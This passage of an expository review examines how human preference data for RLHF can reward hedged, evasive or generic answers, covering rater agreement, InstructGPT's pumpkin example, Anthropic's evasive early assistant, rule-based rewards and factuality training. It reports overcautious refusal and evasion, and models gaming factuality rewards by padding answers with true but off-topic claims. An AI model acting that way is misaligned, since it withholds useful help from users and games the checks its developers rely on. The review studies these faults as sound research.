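| Unscreened raters, general prompts | 77.3% | about 0.55 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Researchers against crowdworkers | about 63% | about 0.26 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% | about 0.23 | *Safe RLHF* |
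| Experts, research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Raters in a panel, picks | 72.1% | 0.42 | *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* |
| Three raters, emotional conversations | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 | *AttuneBench* |

These agreement figures don't rank the teams by skill, because the tasks differ and two similar answers are harder to choose between than a good one and a bad one. They also don't measure accuracy, since raters can agree perfectly when they all miss the same false date or all prefer vague answers.

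Averaging grades from several people makes them much more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, single grades on a scale from 0 to 4 had a reliability of 0.57 (where 1 is perfect), below the usual standard. The average grades of whole panels reached 0.80 on a related measure. Averaging reduces individual error but not any bias the panel shares.

Agreement rates also can't show why raters disagree. Suppose all raters see the same winner in 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters then agree about 71% of the time. If instead each rater has an 83% chance of picking the more popular answer on every pair, two raters agree about 72% of the time. Three raters are unanimous about equally often in both cases. But most pairs in the first case contain no preference to learn, while every pair in the second contains one. Telling the two cases apart requires more raters per pair,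 or asking the same raters the same question again.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

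The paper sorts ratings into four kinds, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100:

- A non-attitude is a rating from someone with no opinion on the matter. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A chatbot avoided taking a position on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored its reply 87 once and 54 another time.
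- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. A chatbot merely repeated the user's message, and one person scored this 47 and then 1.
- A genuine preference reflects something the rater cares about, though it may not be fully formed. One person scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85.

The Kanye West example shows that judgments of noncommittal answers can be unstable. The researchers suggest that a rater can reasonably see such a reply as either balanced or evasive, and that the score depends on which reading occurs to the rater at the time.

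A rater with a settled preference should respond consistently when a project repeats an item after a gap, rewords it without changing its meaning, swaps the order of the two answers, or asks several questions about the same underlying value. Repeating items is the simplest of these tests. In a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 bill. However, these tests miss raters who consistently judge something other than what the developer intended. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test.

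The evidence on how common the problem is has weaknesses. In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to what looked like near-duplicates. Only 65 of these involved identical replies, and only 44 of those replies also came from the same model. In the other cases, the replies may have differed in quality. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but those are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings. They also relied on their own view of which topics people could plausibly have opinions about when sorting the cases.

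Ghafouri and colleagues got their best-known result from a dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. According to the abstract, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

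The paper's appendix supports a smaller figure. In simulations with five raters per prompt, keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure roughly matches the sum of the two counts (28 of 150, or 18.7%), but that sum doesn't measure the effect of filtering. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, so some verdicts would change with any small group of raters. The appendix doesn't include the number that would change if the researchers kept a random half.

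The measure of consistency is also questionable. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious prompts, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme. A rater who scores every privacy prompt 80 counts as consistent, while one who attends to the details of each prompt may not. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

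Their examples of raters contradicting themselves are harder to dismiss, especially when the reply is identical. They also report that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But their findings concern scores for single replies and prompts, and they acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more direct, particularly when one is clearly better.

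### Disagreement worth keeping

Two raters can also disagree because they want different things. One person with a failed loaf wants only the diagnosis, while another wants encouragement first. If each makes the same choice again a month later, neither is making a mistake. Treating their disagreement as noise would discard accurate information about two kinds of user, and averaging their judgments may favour a generic answer that neither would have chosen first.

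Li and colleagues make this case using the same harm scores. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher scores, and more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Background therefore had a real but small effect in this dataset, and most of the disagreement between individuals remains unexplained.

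Other datasets give some support to the idea that taste matters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, where experts can check more of the claims, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Near-ties can't explain that many conflicts, although misreading and carelessness could.

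Some disagreement among raters comes from the question they are asked. When crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* gave a single overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. The raters had presumably been weighing the two qualities differently, and separate questions removed the need to weigh them, which discarding raters or tailoring a model to each user would not have done.

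Developers can distinguish stable disagreement between two groups of raters from random answers only if they keep the individual ratings and repeat some of the questions. If they store only the majority's choice, the two cases look the same. They also lose this information when raters must resolve their differences in a meeting before anyone records a result, as raters at GlobalLogic did.

### Changes in a rater's state

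Even a rater with settled preferences may judge differently when tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that such changes could bias preference data, and they propose an audit to detect them. They are mainly concerned with prolonged stress from distressing material or poor working conditions, though their definition of a rater's state covers both attention and emotion.

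Moods that vary from rater to rater may average out, but stress that pushes many raters in the same direction won't. Suppose that conscientious raters split evenly between two answers, that a fraction $f$ of ratings come from people under stress, and that stress raises the chance of picking one answer by $\delta$. The recorded preference for that answer becomes $0.5 + f\delta$. With $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, it rises from 50% to 53%, which gives the answer a lead of about 0.12 points in the reward model's scores. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions measures the 53% more precisely but doesn't remove the bias. Testing the reward model on further choices by the same raters wouldn't reveal the bias, because those choices would also contain it.

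An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether raters' preferences drift during a working session, or shift among many raters at once after a change in workload. The auditor would have to allow for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. If preferences were stable after those adjustments, that would count against the hypothesis that strain affects raters' judgments. When the records aren't available, the proposal is to study models' answers to 200 prompts, some distressing and some neutral, for signs of the preferences that strained raters might have rewarded.

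So far this rests on argument rather than data. The values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label data for safety, not from people who compare answers. The planned pilot study would use three versions of a Tulu 3 model, but OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied ratings for that model's preference training. The pilot could show whether the measurements of emotional style work, but not whether raters' stress caused that style, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge.

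They expect strained raters to reward immediate emotional validation and the resulting models to hedge less when users are in distress, so their hypothesis also doesn't predict vague or hedged answers in general. Fatigue might act more like a tight deadline, making raters check less. A company with time-stamped ratings could measure the effect of fatigue by giving raters the same kinds of pairs early and late in a shift and comparing how often they choose the vaguer answer.

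## Writing the rater instructions, and how models changed when they changed

Even a rested, well-paid and consistent rater needs to know what counts as a better answer. Developers define this in written instructions, so people suspect the instructions when a model turns out vague or evasive. The strongest evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers change only the instructions. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because the developer changed other things too. In many cases, including the best-known case of hedging, the only evidence is a developer's conjecture about why its model behaves as it does.

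### Whose standard the rater applies

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might do. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they help the developer learn a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, raters decide for themselves, and the developer has reason to accept their decision because they represent the public. The table gives Coyne's sample questions for each model.

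| Model | A question that suits it | Whom to hire | What disagreement between raters means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People who judge as the developer would | Somebody has misapplied the standard |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with the relevant expertise | Somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Opinion is divided |
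| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative group | Members of the public want different things |

Suppose a rater picks the vague reply to the baker with the dense loaf. Under the extension model, this is a mistake if the developer wants specific answers, though the rater can hardly know that unless the developer has said so. Under the evidence model, it is a mistake if the rater was asked which reply correctly explains the dense loaf. Under the authority model, it may not be a mistake, because the developer has some reason to provide vague replies if a representative group likes them.

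Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 work under extension, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" and screened raters for agreement with them. Anthropic's early work falls under evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. It would not qualify as authority on Coyne's terms, because about 20 people did most of the work, so the crowd doesn't represent the public. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset, Community Alignment, that comes closer to qualifying. Its 3,603 raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric.

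Many projects never tell raters which standard to apply. OpenAI's instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whether the rater should follow company policy, community standards or a personal view. Coyne thinks that raters then choose different standards, and that this may partly explain why they agree so little. This is a conjecture, and OpenAI's own raters don't fit it well, because they agreed with one another more often than the raters in most later projects. Whether Coyne is right affects the remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when raters disagree because they read "helpful" differently, the developer should clarify the question, and that tailoring models to individual users makes sense only when people's values differ.

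Coyne recommends that the developer set the style, knowledgeable people judge accuracy, and a representative group decide how to handle political controversy. Hedging involves both style and accuracy, so a rater who is told only about style can judge how a hedge is worded but not whether the doubt is real.

### OpenAI's two orders of priority

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the second order reflected what they really cared about. Using it in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

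Under the test instructions, raters had to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher in most cases. They could rank the more helpful answer first only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law, therapy or a loan application.

If one answer to the baker is specific but gets a detail slightly wrong, and another is vague but true throughout, the specific answer should win under the training order because it is more helpful. It should also win under the test rules, because a small mistake about bread doesn't put anyone's health at risk. If the question is about medication instead, the vague answer wins under the test rules. A rule that puts truth first can therefore reward vagueness even if vagueness isn't part of the rule. But OpenAI used that rule for its final tests, so it is a poor explanation for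 anything InstructGPT learned in training.

In the published excerpt from the test instructions, OpenAI also warned raters against empty answers and told them to count overly long or rambling replies as unhelpful. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should correct the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear", so OpenAI had recognised by then that a show of doubt can mislead. OpenAI also generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, a practice Google ended for its own contractors in December 2024.

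Ouyang and colleagues don't compare ratings of the same answers under both orders, so the effect of changing the order is unknown. They also revised the instructions throughout the project as they gave raters feedback and found confusing or inconsistent passages. The training data presumably includes judgments made under several versions.

### The cannonball and the pumpkin

The best-known case of instructions apparently causing hedging comes from the same project. Ouyang and colleagues asked two models what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT's answer was that the result could not be predicted accurately. It then listed factors such as the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the force of the impact, and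 ended with some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it.

The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. InstructGPT's reply is more hedged than vague, since it names particular factors and includes the right outcome. But it expresses much more doubt than the question warrants and leaves the right outcome until last.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging emerged "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", which means acknowledging the limits of what one knows. They think OpenAI's raters may have tended to reward hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference.

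The developers present this as a conjecture. It is true only if the instruction made raters choose hedged answers more often, the reward model learned to score hedges highly even on easy questions, and training then made such answers more common. The paper doesn't measure hedging at any of these stages. The team also chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily.

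Other explanations fit the same reply. Raters might like hedged answers without any encouragement. The model might have picked up the style from the raters' own written answers, which it imitated in the first step. Or raters might have rewarded humility only on hard questions, as OpenAI presumably intended, while the reward model failed to learn the difference between hard and easy ones. In that case the instruction would have been sound and the raters would have followed it.

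In a second example from the paper, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its reply was that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that it was up to each individual to decide. Ouyang and colleagues treat this as a different fault, a failure to reject a false premise, and attribute it to a shortage of false-premise prompts in the training data. But the sock reply has much the same structure as the pumpkin reply. The two may have separate causes, or a general tendency to avoid committing to an answer may explain both.

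The training also had benefits a developer would want to keep. The team tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, with a prompt telling them to answer "I have no comment" when unsure. The InstructGPT models leaned towards true but uninformative replies over confident falsehoods, more so than GPT-3. If the humility instruction contributed to that caution, deleting it could make the model less honest as well as less hesitant.

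Ouyang and colleagues thought adversarial data collection, in which raters look for prompts that expose a fault and then judge the answers, could greatly reduce the hedging. They didn't propose new wording for the instructions, but they called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the resulting model. Coyne was still asking for such work in 2026. The most direct test would give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same answers, include the line about humility in only one group's instructions, and train a separate model on each group's choices.

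### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. The raters had apparently followed their instructions, since Anthropic had asked them to consider only harm for those requests, and "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be.

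For its next round of tests, Anthropic told raters that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the evasive one. In earlier tests, the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had been rated far more harmless than a version trained only for helpfulness. Under the new instruction the gap was much smaller, which the researchers attributed to the penalty on evasion.

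This case compares tests before and after the instruction changed, because Anthropic used the new instruction only to evaluate models. The new model that *Constitutional AI* introduced was almost never evasive, but it hadn't learned this from raters working under the new instruction. It learned to be harmless from comparisons made by an AI grader applying a list of written principles. The case is good evidence that one added sentence can change which model looks better to raters. It is weaker evidence about how the sentence would affect a model in training, because Anthropic also changed the source of the judgments. The case also concerns evasion rather than vagueness.

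### Rules in place of a general impression

Developers also tried replacing broad criteria with narrow questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They divided good behaviour into separate rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters about one rule at a time. Raters tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. In other conversations, they chose the best reply.

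Under this kind of pressure, Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time, about a third as often as the chatbot it was built from. This is another before-and-after comparison, and DeepMind had also trained Sparrow on raters' general preferences and let it quote evidence from web searches, so the wording of the questions can't explain the whole improvement. Prohibitions also do little to discourage vague answers. A vague reply about pensions gives no financial advice and breaks few rules of any kind, so raters can mark it down only in the general comparison.

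Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that raters fill gaps in safety instructions with their own habits. For requests about self-harm, for example, they observed that some raters favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers also warn that imprecise instructions can make a model overcautious or judgmental, though this is their conjecture.

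Their solution was to write small rules, for instance that a refusal should not be judgmental, and have an AI grader check each one. The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines behaving safely with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety judgments. The two methods differed in who did the judging as well as in how precise the rules were, so the comparison doesn't show that the same raters would have done better with clearer instructions.

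Detailed guidelines may also fail to influence the judgment that enters the data. *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, gave raters scoring criteria on three core dimensions, worked examples, and extra guidelines for different types of prompt. Raters also had to highlight the faulty passages in each answer. But they chose between two answers by overall preference, without detailed criteria, so a rater could mark an answer down for lack of substance and still prefer it.

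### Experiments that change only the instructions

Researchers have run controlled experiments on instructions, but the two described here didn't measure hedging or vagueness. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of the instructions for an AI grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The grader scored answers to the same prompts under each version. The researchers then used each set of scores to train the same smaller model by direct preference optimisation, with the same number of pairs each time, and tested the resulting models on several benchmarks.

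| How the grader judged | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| (Starting model, with no preference training) | 34.03 |
| One answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two answers together, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers together, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers together, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two answers together, general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
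| Two answers together, detailed guidelines for each task and an explanation | 40.33 |

Adding general guidelines lowered the average by only 0.17 points, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered it by another 0.90. Whether the grader saw one answer or two made a bigger difference, about 2 points. He et al. conclude that detailed checklists restrict the grader's judgment and that simple prompts work better.

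I would not extend that conclusion to human raters.

An AI grader's training already gives it a standard for good answers, whereas people may have quite different standards until someone explains the task. Language models also wrote the detailed guidelines, so the fault may lie in those particular guidelines rather than in detail itself. A model can also start to hedge more while its benchmark average stays the same.

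*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on people, using a simple game instead of chatbot answers. Participants learned to steer a vehicle around a grid, gaining or losing points as they moved, and then compared pairs of short paths. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The last two questions can have different answers, because a path may collect points now while heading away from the goal.

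The wording had small effects. With nine people in each group, asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly towards the paths that earned more points. Asking about decision-making produced a shift too small to distinguish from chance. In a version of the game that involved luck, a reworded question significantly moved people towards a standard the researchers weren't aiming for.

Training people had a much clearer effect. When participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised with feedback, their choices followed the intended standard closely. When they moved to a different game, only those taught the simpler standard successfully applied what they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure of those taught the harder standard to fatigue.

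Nine or ten people judging paths on a grid can't settle what happened at OpenAI, but the results make the humility story more plausible by showing that an instruction can move judgments in a direction its writer didn't intend. They also make it less plausible in one respect, because a single line may move judgments only slightly unless the developer backs it up with training, as OpenAI did with its onboarding and shared chat room. Even a slight shift could matter if it were consistent.

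### What different datasets reward

Another approach is to work out from the finished data what raters rewarded. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts written principles that explain a set of choices, which a developer could compare with the instructions it gave raters. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and reports finding over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

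Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of answers, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference in each dataset, about four of which apply to any given pair. A language model described each kind in words, and a statistical model estimated how much each kind changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

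The table shows the results most relevant to hedging and evasion. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early data. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. The Reddit data comes from votes on people's comments.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
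| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

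Direct, relevant answers did well across the datasets, so these figures give little support to the idea that raters generally like noncommittal answers. PRISM's participants come closest to an exception, but they favoured balance. They disliked one-sided opinions, and disliked a refusal to take any position even more.

The HH-RLHF result could be reconciled with Anthropic's claim that its crowdworkers rewarded evasion. The same raters also marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, again by 14 points. They may have disliked deflection in ordinary conversation and rewarded it when the request was harmful, which is what Anthropic described. The feature also combines stated uncertainty with deflection, so we can't tell from it which of the two the raters disliked.

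Anthropic asked its raters to consider harm, while visitors to LMArena and Reddit vote as they please. This difference in instructions may explain some of the differences between the datasets, but the voters, prompts and answers differ too. Movva and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, not causes.

Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment counts against instructions as the main explanation. Both projects gave people the same instruction for starting conversations about values, yet the two datasets measure different things. Paired answers in PRISM often differ in whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment they differ in content, such as practical steps versus advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues think this is probably because the projects produced the answers differently. PRISM sampled from 21 models with a lot of randomness, while Community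 Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values.

The way a project produces the answers raters compare limits what any instruction can achieve. If both answers in every pair are equally vague, raters can't reward specificity, however clearly the developer asks them to.

People's general statements about what they value may also be a poor basis for instructions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the reasons raters wrote for particular choices in HelpSteer2 with PRISM participants' survey answers about what they want from AI. Words about directness appeared in 14.2% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 8.3% of the survey answers. For tone, the figures were 3.6% and 25.5%, and for safety, 2.5% and 10.7%. Keyword counts are crude, and the two groups were different people. Still, a developer who wrote instructions from the survey would probably say a lot about tone and too little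 about answering the question.

### What the published specifications ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both address vague answers. For cases where a model may be unsure, the Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also warns against "excessive hedging", such as remarking that no single solution suits everyone. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and lists "needless caveats" among the signs of overcaution, but also asks it to be open about how confident it is.

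OpenAI's ranking is more precise than an instruction to reward humility. Under it, InstructGPT's reply about the pumpkin would rank below a plain statement that the pumpkin will burst. But the ranking works only if the rater knows the right answer. A rater who can't check the answer can't tell the best outcome from the worst, because both are confident.

Little is known about how much raters use these documents. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended researchers and raters to use it as a guideline for producing RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidance it had already used. The guides that leaked from its contractors' projects in 2026 are separate documents with their own descriptions of an excellent response.

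Anthropic has been clearer about AI graders. In January 2026 it said that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, so the constitution serves as the rater instructions in that part of the process. Neither company has published a test of whether its models hedged differently after the wording of its document changed.

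## Why vague and generic answers can win comparisons

Careful raters with sensible instructions can still produce preference data that favours vague or generic answers. A rater who looks for errors will find more of them in a specific answer, because a vague one makes few claims that could be wrong. When raters want different things, a generic answer can win most of its comparisons without being anyone's first choice. Both effects can occur even if no rater likes vagueness, which matters because in the main experiment on this question, people mostly rejected vague answers while the reward models scored them higher.

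### Vague claims are hard to fault

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The home baker with the dense loaf gets two replies. One makes five specific claims, about the rising time, temperature, starter, flour and oven, each with a 90% chance of being right. The other is vague and makes no claim that anyone could check. The rater spots half of all errors, rejects any answer in which they spot one, and otherwise prefers the specific answer 60% of the time.

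The chance that a given claim is wrong and that the rater notices is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. All five claims get past the rater with probability $0.95^5$, about 0.77, so the specific answer wins 0.77 × 0.6, or 46%, of comparisons. If the rater spots a share $s$ of errors, the general formula is

$$P(\text{specific answer wins}) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.1s)^5$$

The last column of the table gives the score gap that a reward model would learn from such choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

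| Share of errors the rater spots | How often the specific answer wins | Its lead over the vague answer in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 |
| 36% | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 46% | −0.14 |
| All | 35% | −0.60 |

The rows differ only in how strictly the rater checks facts, while the rater's preference for specific answers stays the same. Stricter fact-checking alone therefore makes vague answers win more often. Adding detail to the specific answer has the same effect. If it makes ten claims instead of five and the rater spots half the errors, it wins only 36% of the time.

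Many of these rejections are reasonable. About 41% of the five-claim answers contain at least one error, and if the question were about a drug dose, one error would be enough to reject the answer. But the vague answer loses nothing for what it leaves out, because raters can overlook a missing number more easily than a wrong one. Termignon and colleagues, who run the French government's comparison site, list factual completeness among the qualities that choosing between two answers may fail to capture.

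The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. One is that a rater who spots an error in the specific answer always rejects it. If the rater still picked that answer 30% of the time after finding a mistake, it would win 53% of comparisons overall. The other is that a tenth of the claims are wrong. If 98% of claims were right, the specific answer would win 54% of comparisons even if the rater caught every error. So this mechanism should weaken as models become more accurate, and be strongest on subjects where they still make a lot of mistakes.

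Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that the preference they measured arises because vague statements are harder to prove false and so draw fewer penalties in training data, but they didn't test this. Some evidence comes from a different setting, where researchers train language models using scores from automatic fact-checkers. VeriScore, for example, uses language models to split an answer into claims and compare each one with web search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the results support, so an answer whose only claim is supported has the same precision as an answer with fifty claims, all supported.

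*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that rewarding precision can lead a model to write shorter, less detailed answers, because getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right. In one step, the researchers had a small Llama model write ten answers to each prompt, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The same step also taught the model to reason before answering, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop.

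In their next experiment, by contrast, they used reinforcement learning to reward precision alone, and the number of supported claims rose to 30.0. This may be because the formula still gave a higher score for extra correct claims. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers divided the number of supported claims by the total plus one, so a single correct claim scored 0.50, five scored 0.83 and fifty scored 0.98.

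The model also padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. An AI grader preferred the new answers over the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and only 36.9% of the time when the researchers added an explicit bonus for detail. When they rewarded both precision and relevance, without the bonus for detail, the figure rose to 54.4%.

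*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives more direct evidence of vagueness, with sample answers from a model trained on VeriScore and from one trained on an all-or-nothing fact check. The VeriScore model wrote more superficial, higher-level text, while the other kept its detail. This fits poorly with the arithmetic above, in which rejecting an answer for any error hurts the specific one. But sample answers can't settle the matter, and a model in training can respond to an all-or-nothing check by correcting its claims instead of dropping them.

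Checking relevance as well as truth doesn't always prevent padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a reward with a relevance term, and found that a model could still raise its score with true but off-topic claims, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term.

### Everyone's second choice

The second mechanism works even when no answer contains an error. Suppose the baker writes only, "My sourdough came out dense. What went wrong?" Three raters judge the replies as if the loaf were their own. One has a cold kitchen and wants an answer about rising time. Another has neglected their starter, and the third has switched to wholemeal flour. Each rater ranks the answer specific to their own case first, a generic checklist second, and the other two specific answers last.

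Between the checklist and the answer about rising time, the rater with the cold kitchen votes for rising time and the other two vote for the checklist. The checklist beats the other specific answers two to one in the same way, although nobody ranked it first. If raters choose at random between two answers that don't fit their case, the three specific answers tie with one another. A reward model trained on these choices would score the checklist $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points, higher than each of them.

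The reward model is correct here, since two thirds of the raters prefer the checklist in each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved a general version of this result. When raters' choices depend on something the data doesn't record, such as what kind of kitchen the rater has, standard training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The checklist's score is 0.67. Each specific answer has a one-in-three chance against the checklist and an even chance against the other two specific answers, which averages 0.44.

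A generic answer beats a specific one if fewer than half the raters want that specific answer and the rest prefer the generic one. With ten equally common causes of dense bread, the checklist would win 90% of its comparisons. With two, it would only tie. If 60% of raters wanted the answer about rising time, that answer would beat the checklist. The details in the baker's original question are so useful because two hours at 18 °C points every rater towards the same diagnosis. Pooling should favour generic answers most when prompts are short and leave a lot to guess.

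Whether the checklist deserves to win depends on how much each rater likes each answer, which a plain comparison doesn't record. If each rater would give their preferred answer 10 points out of 10, the checklist 5 and the other specific answers 4, a specific answer averages 6 points across the three raters, more than the checklist, but the checklist still beats it two to one. If the other specific answers are worth only 1 point, because they would lead the baker to fix the wrong thing, a specific answer averages 4 and the checklist is the better compromise.

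When a baker asks for advice, the best reply might be to ask about their kitchen, starter and flour. But Movva and colleagues found that Anthropic's early raters tended to prefer direct advice to clarifying questions. When raters reward immediate answers but disagree about which one is best, training on their preferences can favor an answer that suits most people moderately well.

The two mechanisms reward different faults. The checklist may contain half a dozen checkable claims, so a strict fact-checker would sometimes reject it. A reply that "many things affect how bread turns out" is nearly impossible to fault, but few raters would rank it second. An experiment on vague answers therefore tests the first mechanism better than the second.

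### The main test of vagueness

Ordinary preference data can't easily show whether a judge likes vagueness itself, because a vague answer usually differs from its rival in many other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate it with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them in three steps:

1. It answered a question as helpfully as it could.
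2. It rewrote the answer to be more general and high-level, so that it sounded comprehensive by touching on more topics but gave too little detail about any of them.
3. It rewrote the vague version to be precise and concrete, going deeper into the most relevant topic while keeping roughly the same length.

The test compared the versions from the second and third steps. It left out the original answer because rewriting leaves its own traces in a text, and comparing two rewrites meant that both versions had them.

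The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For vagueness, they took 78 questions from KIWI, a collection of human-written questions about language-processing research, and generated 22 more on similar subjects. They chose scientific questions because these call for detail, so preferring the vague version would clearly be a fault.

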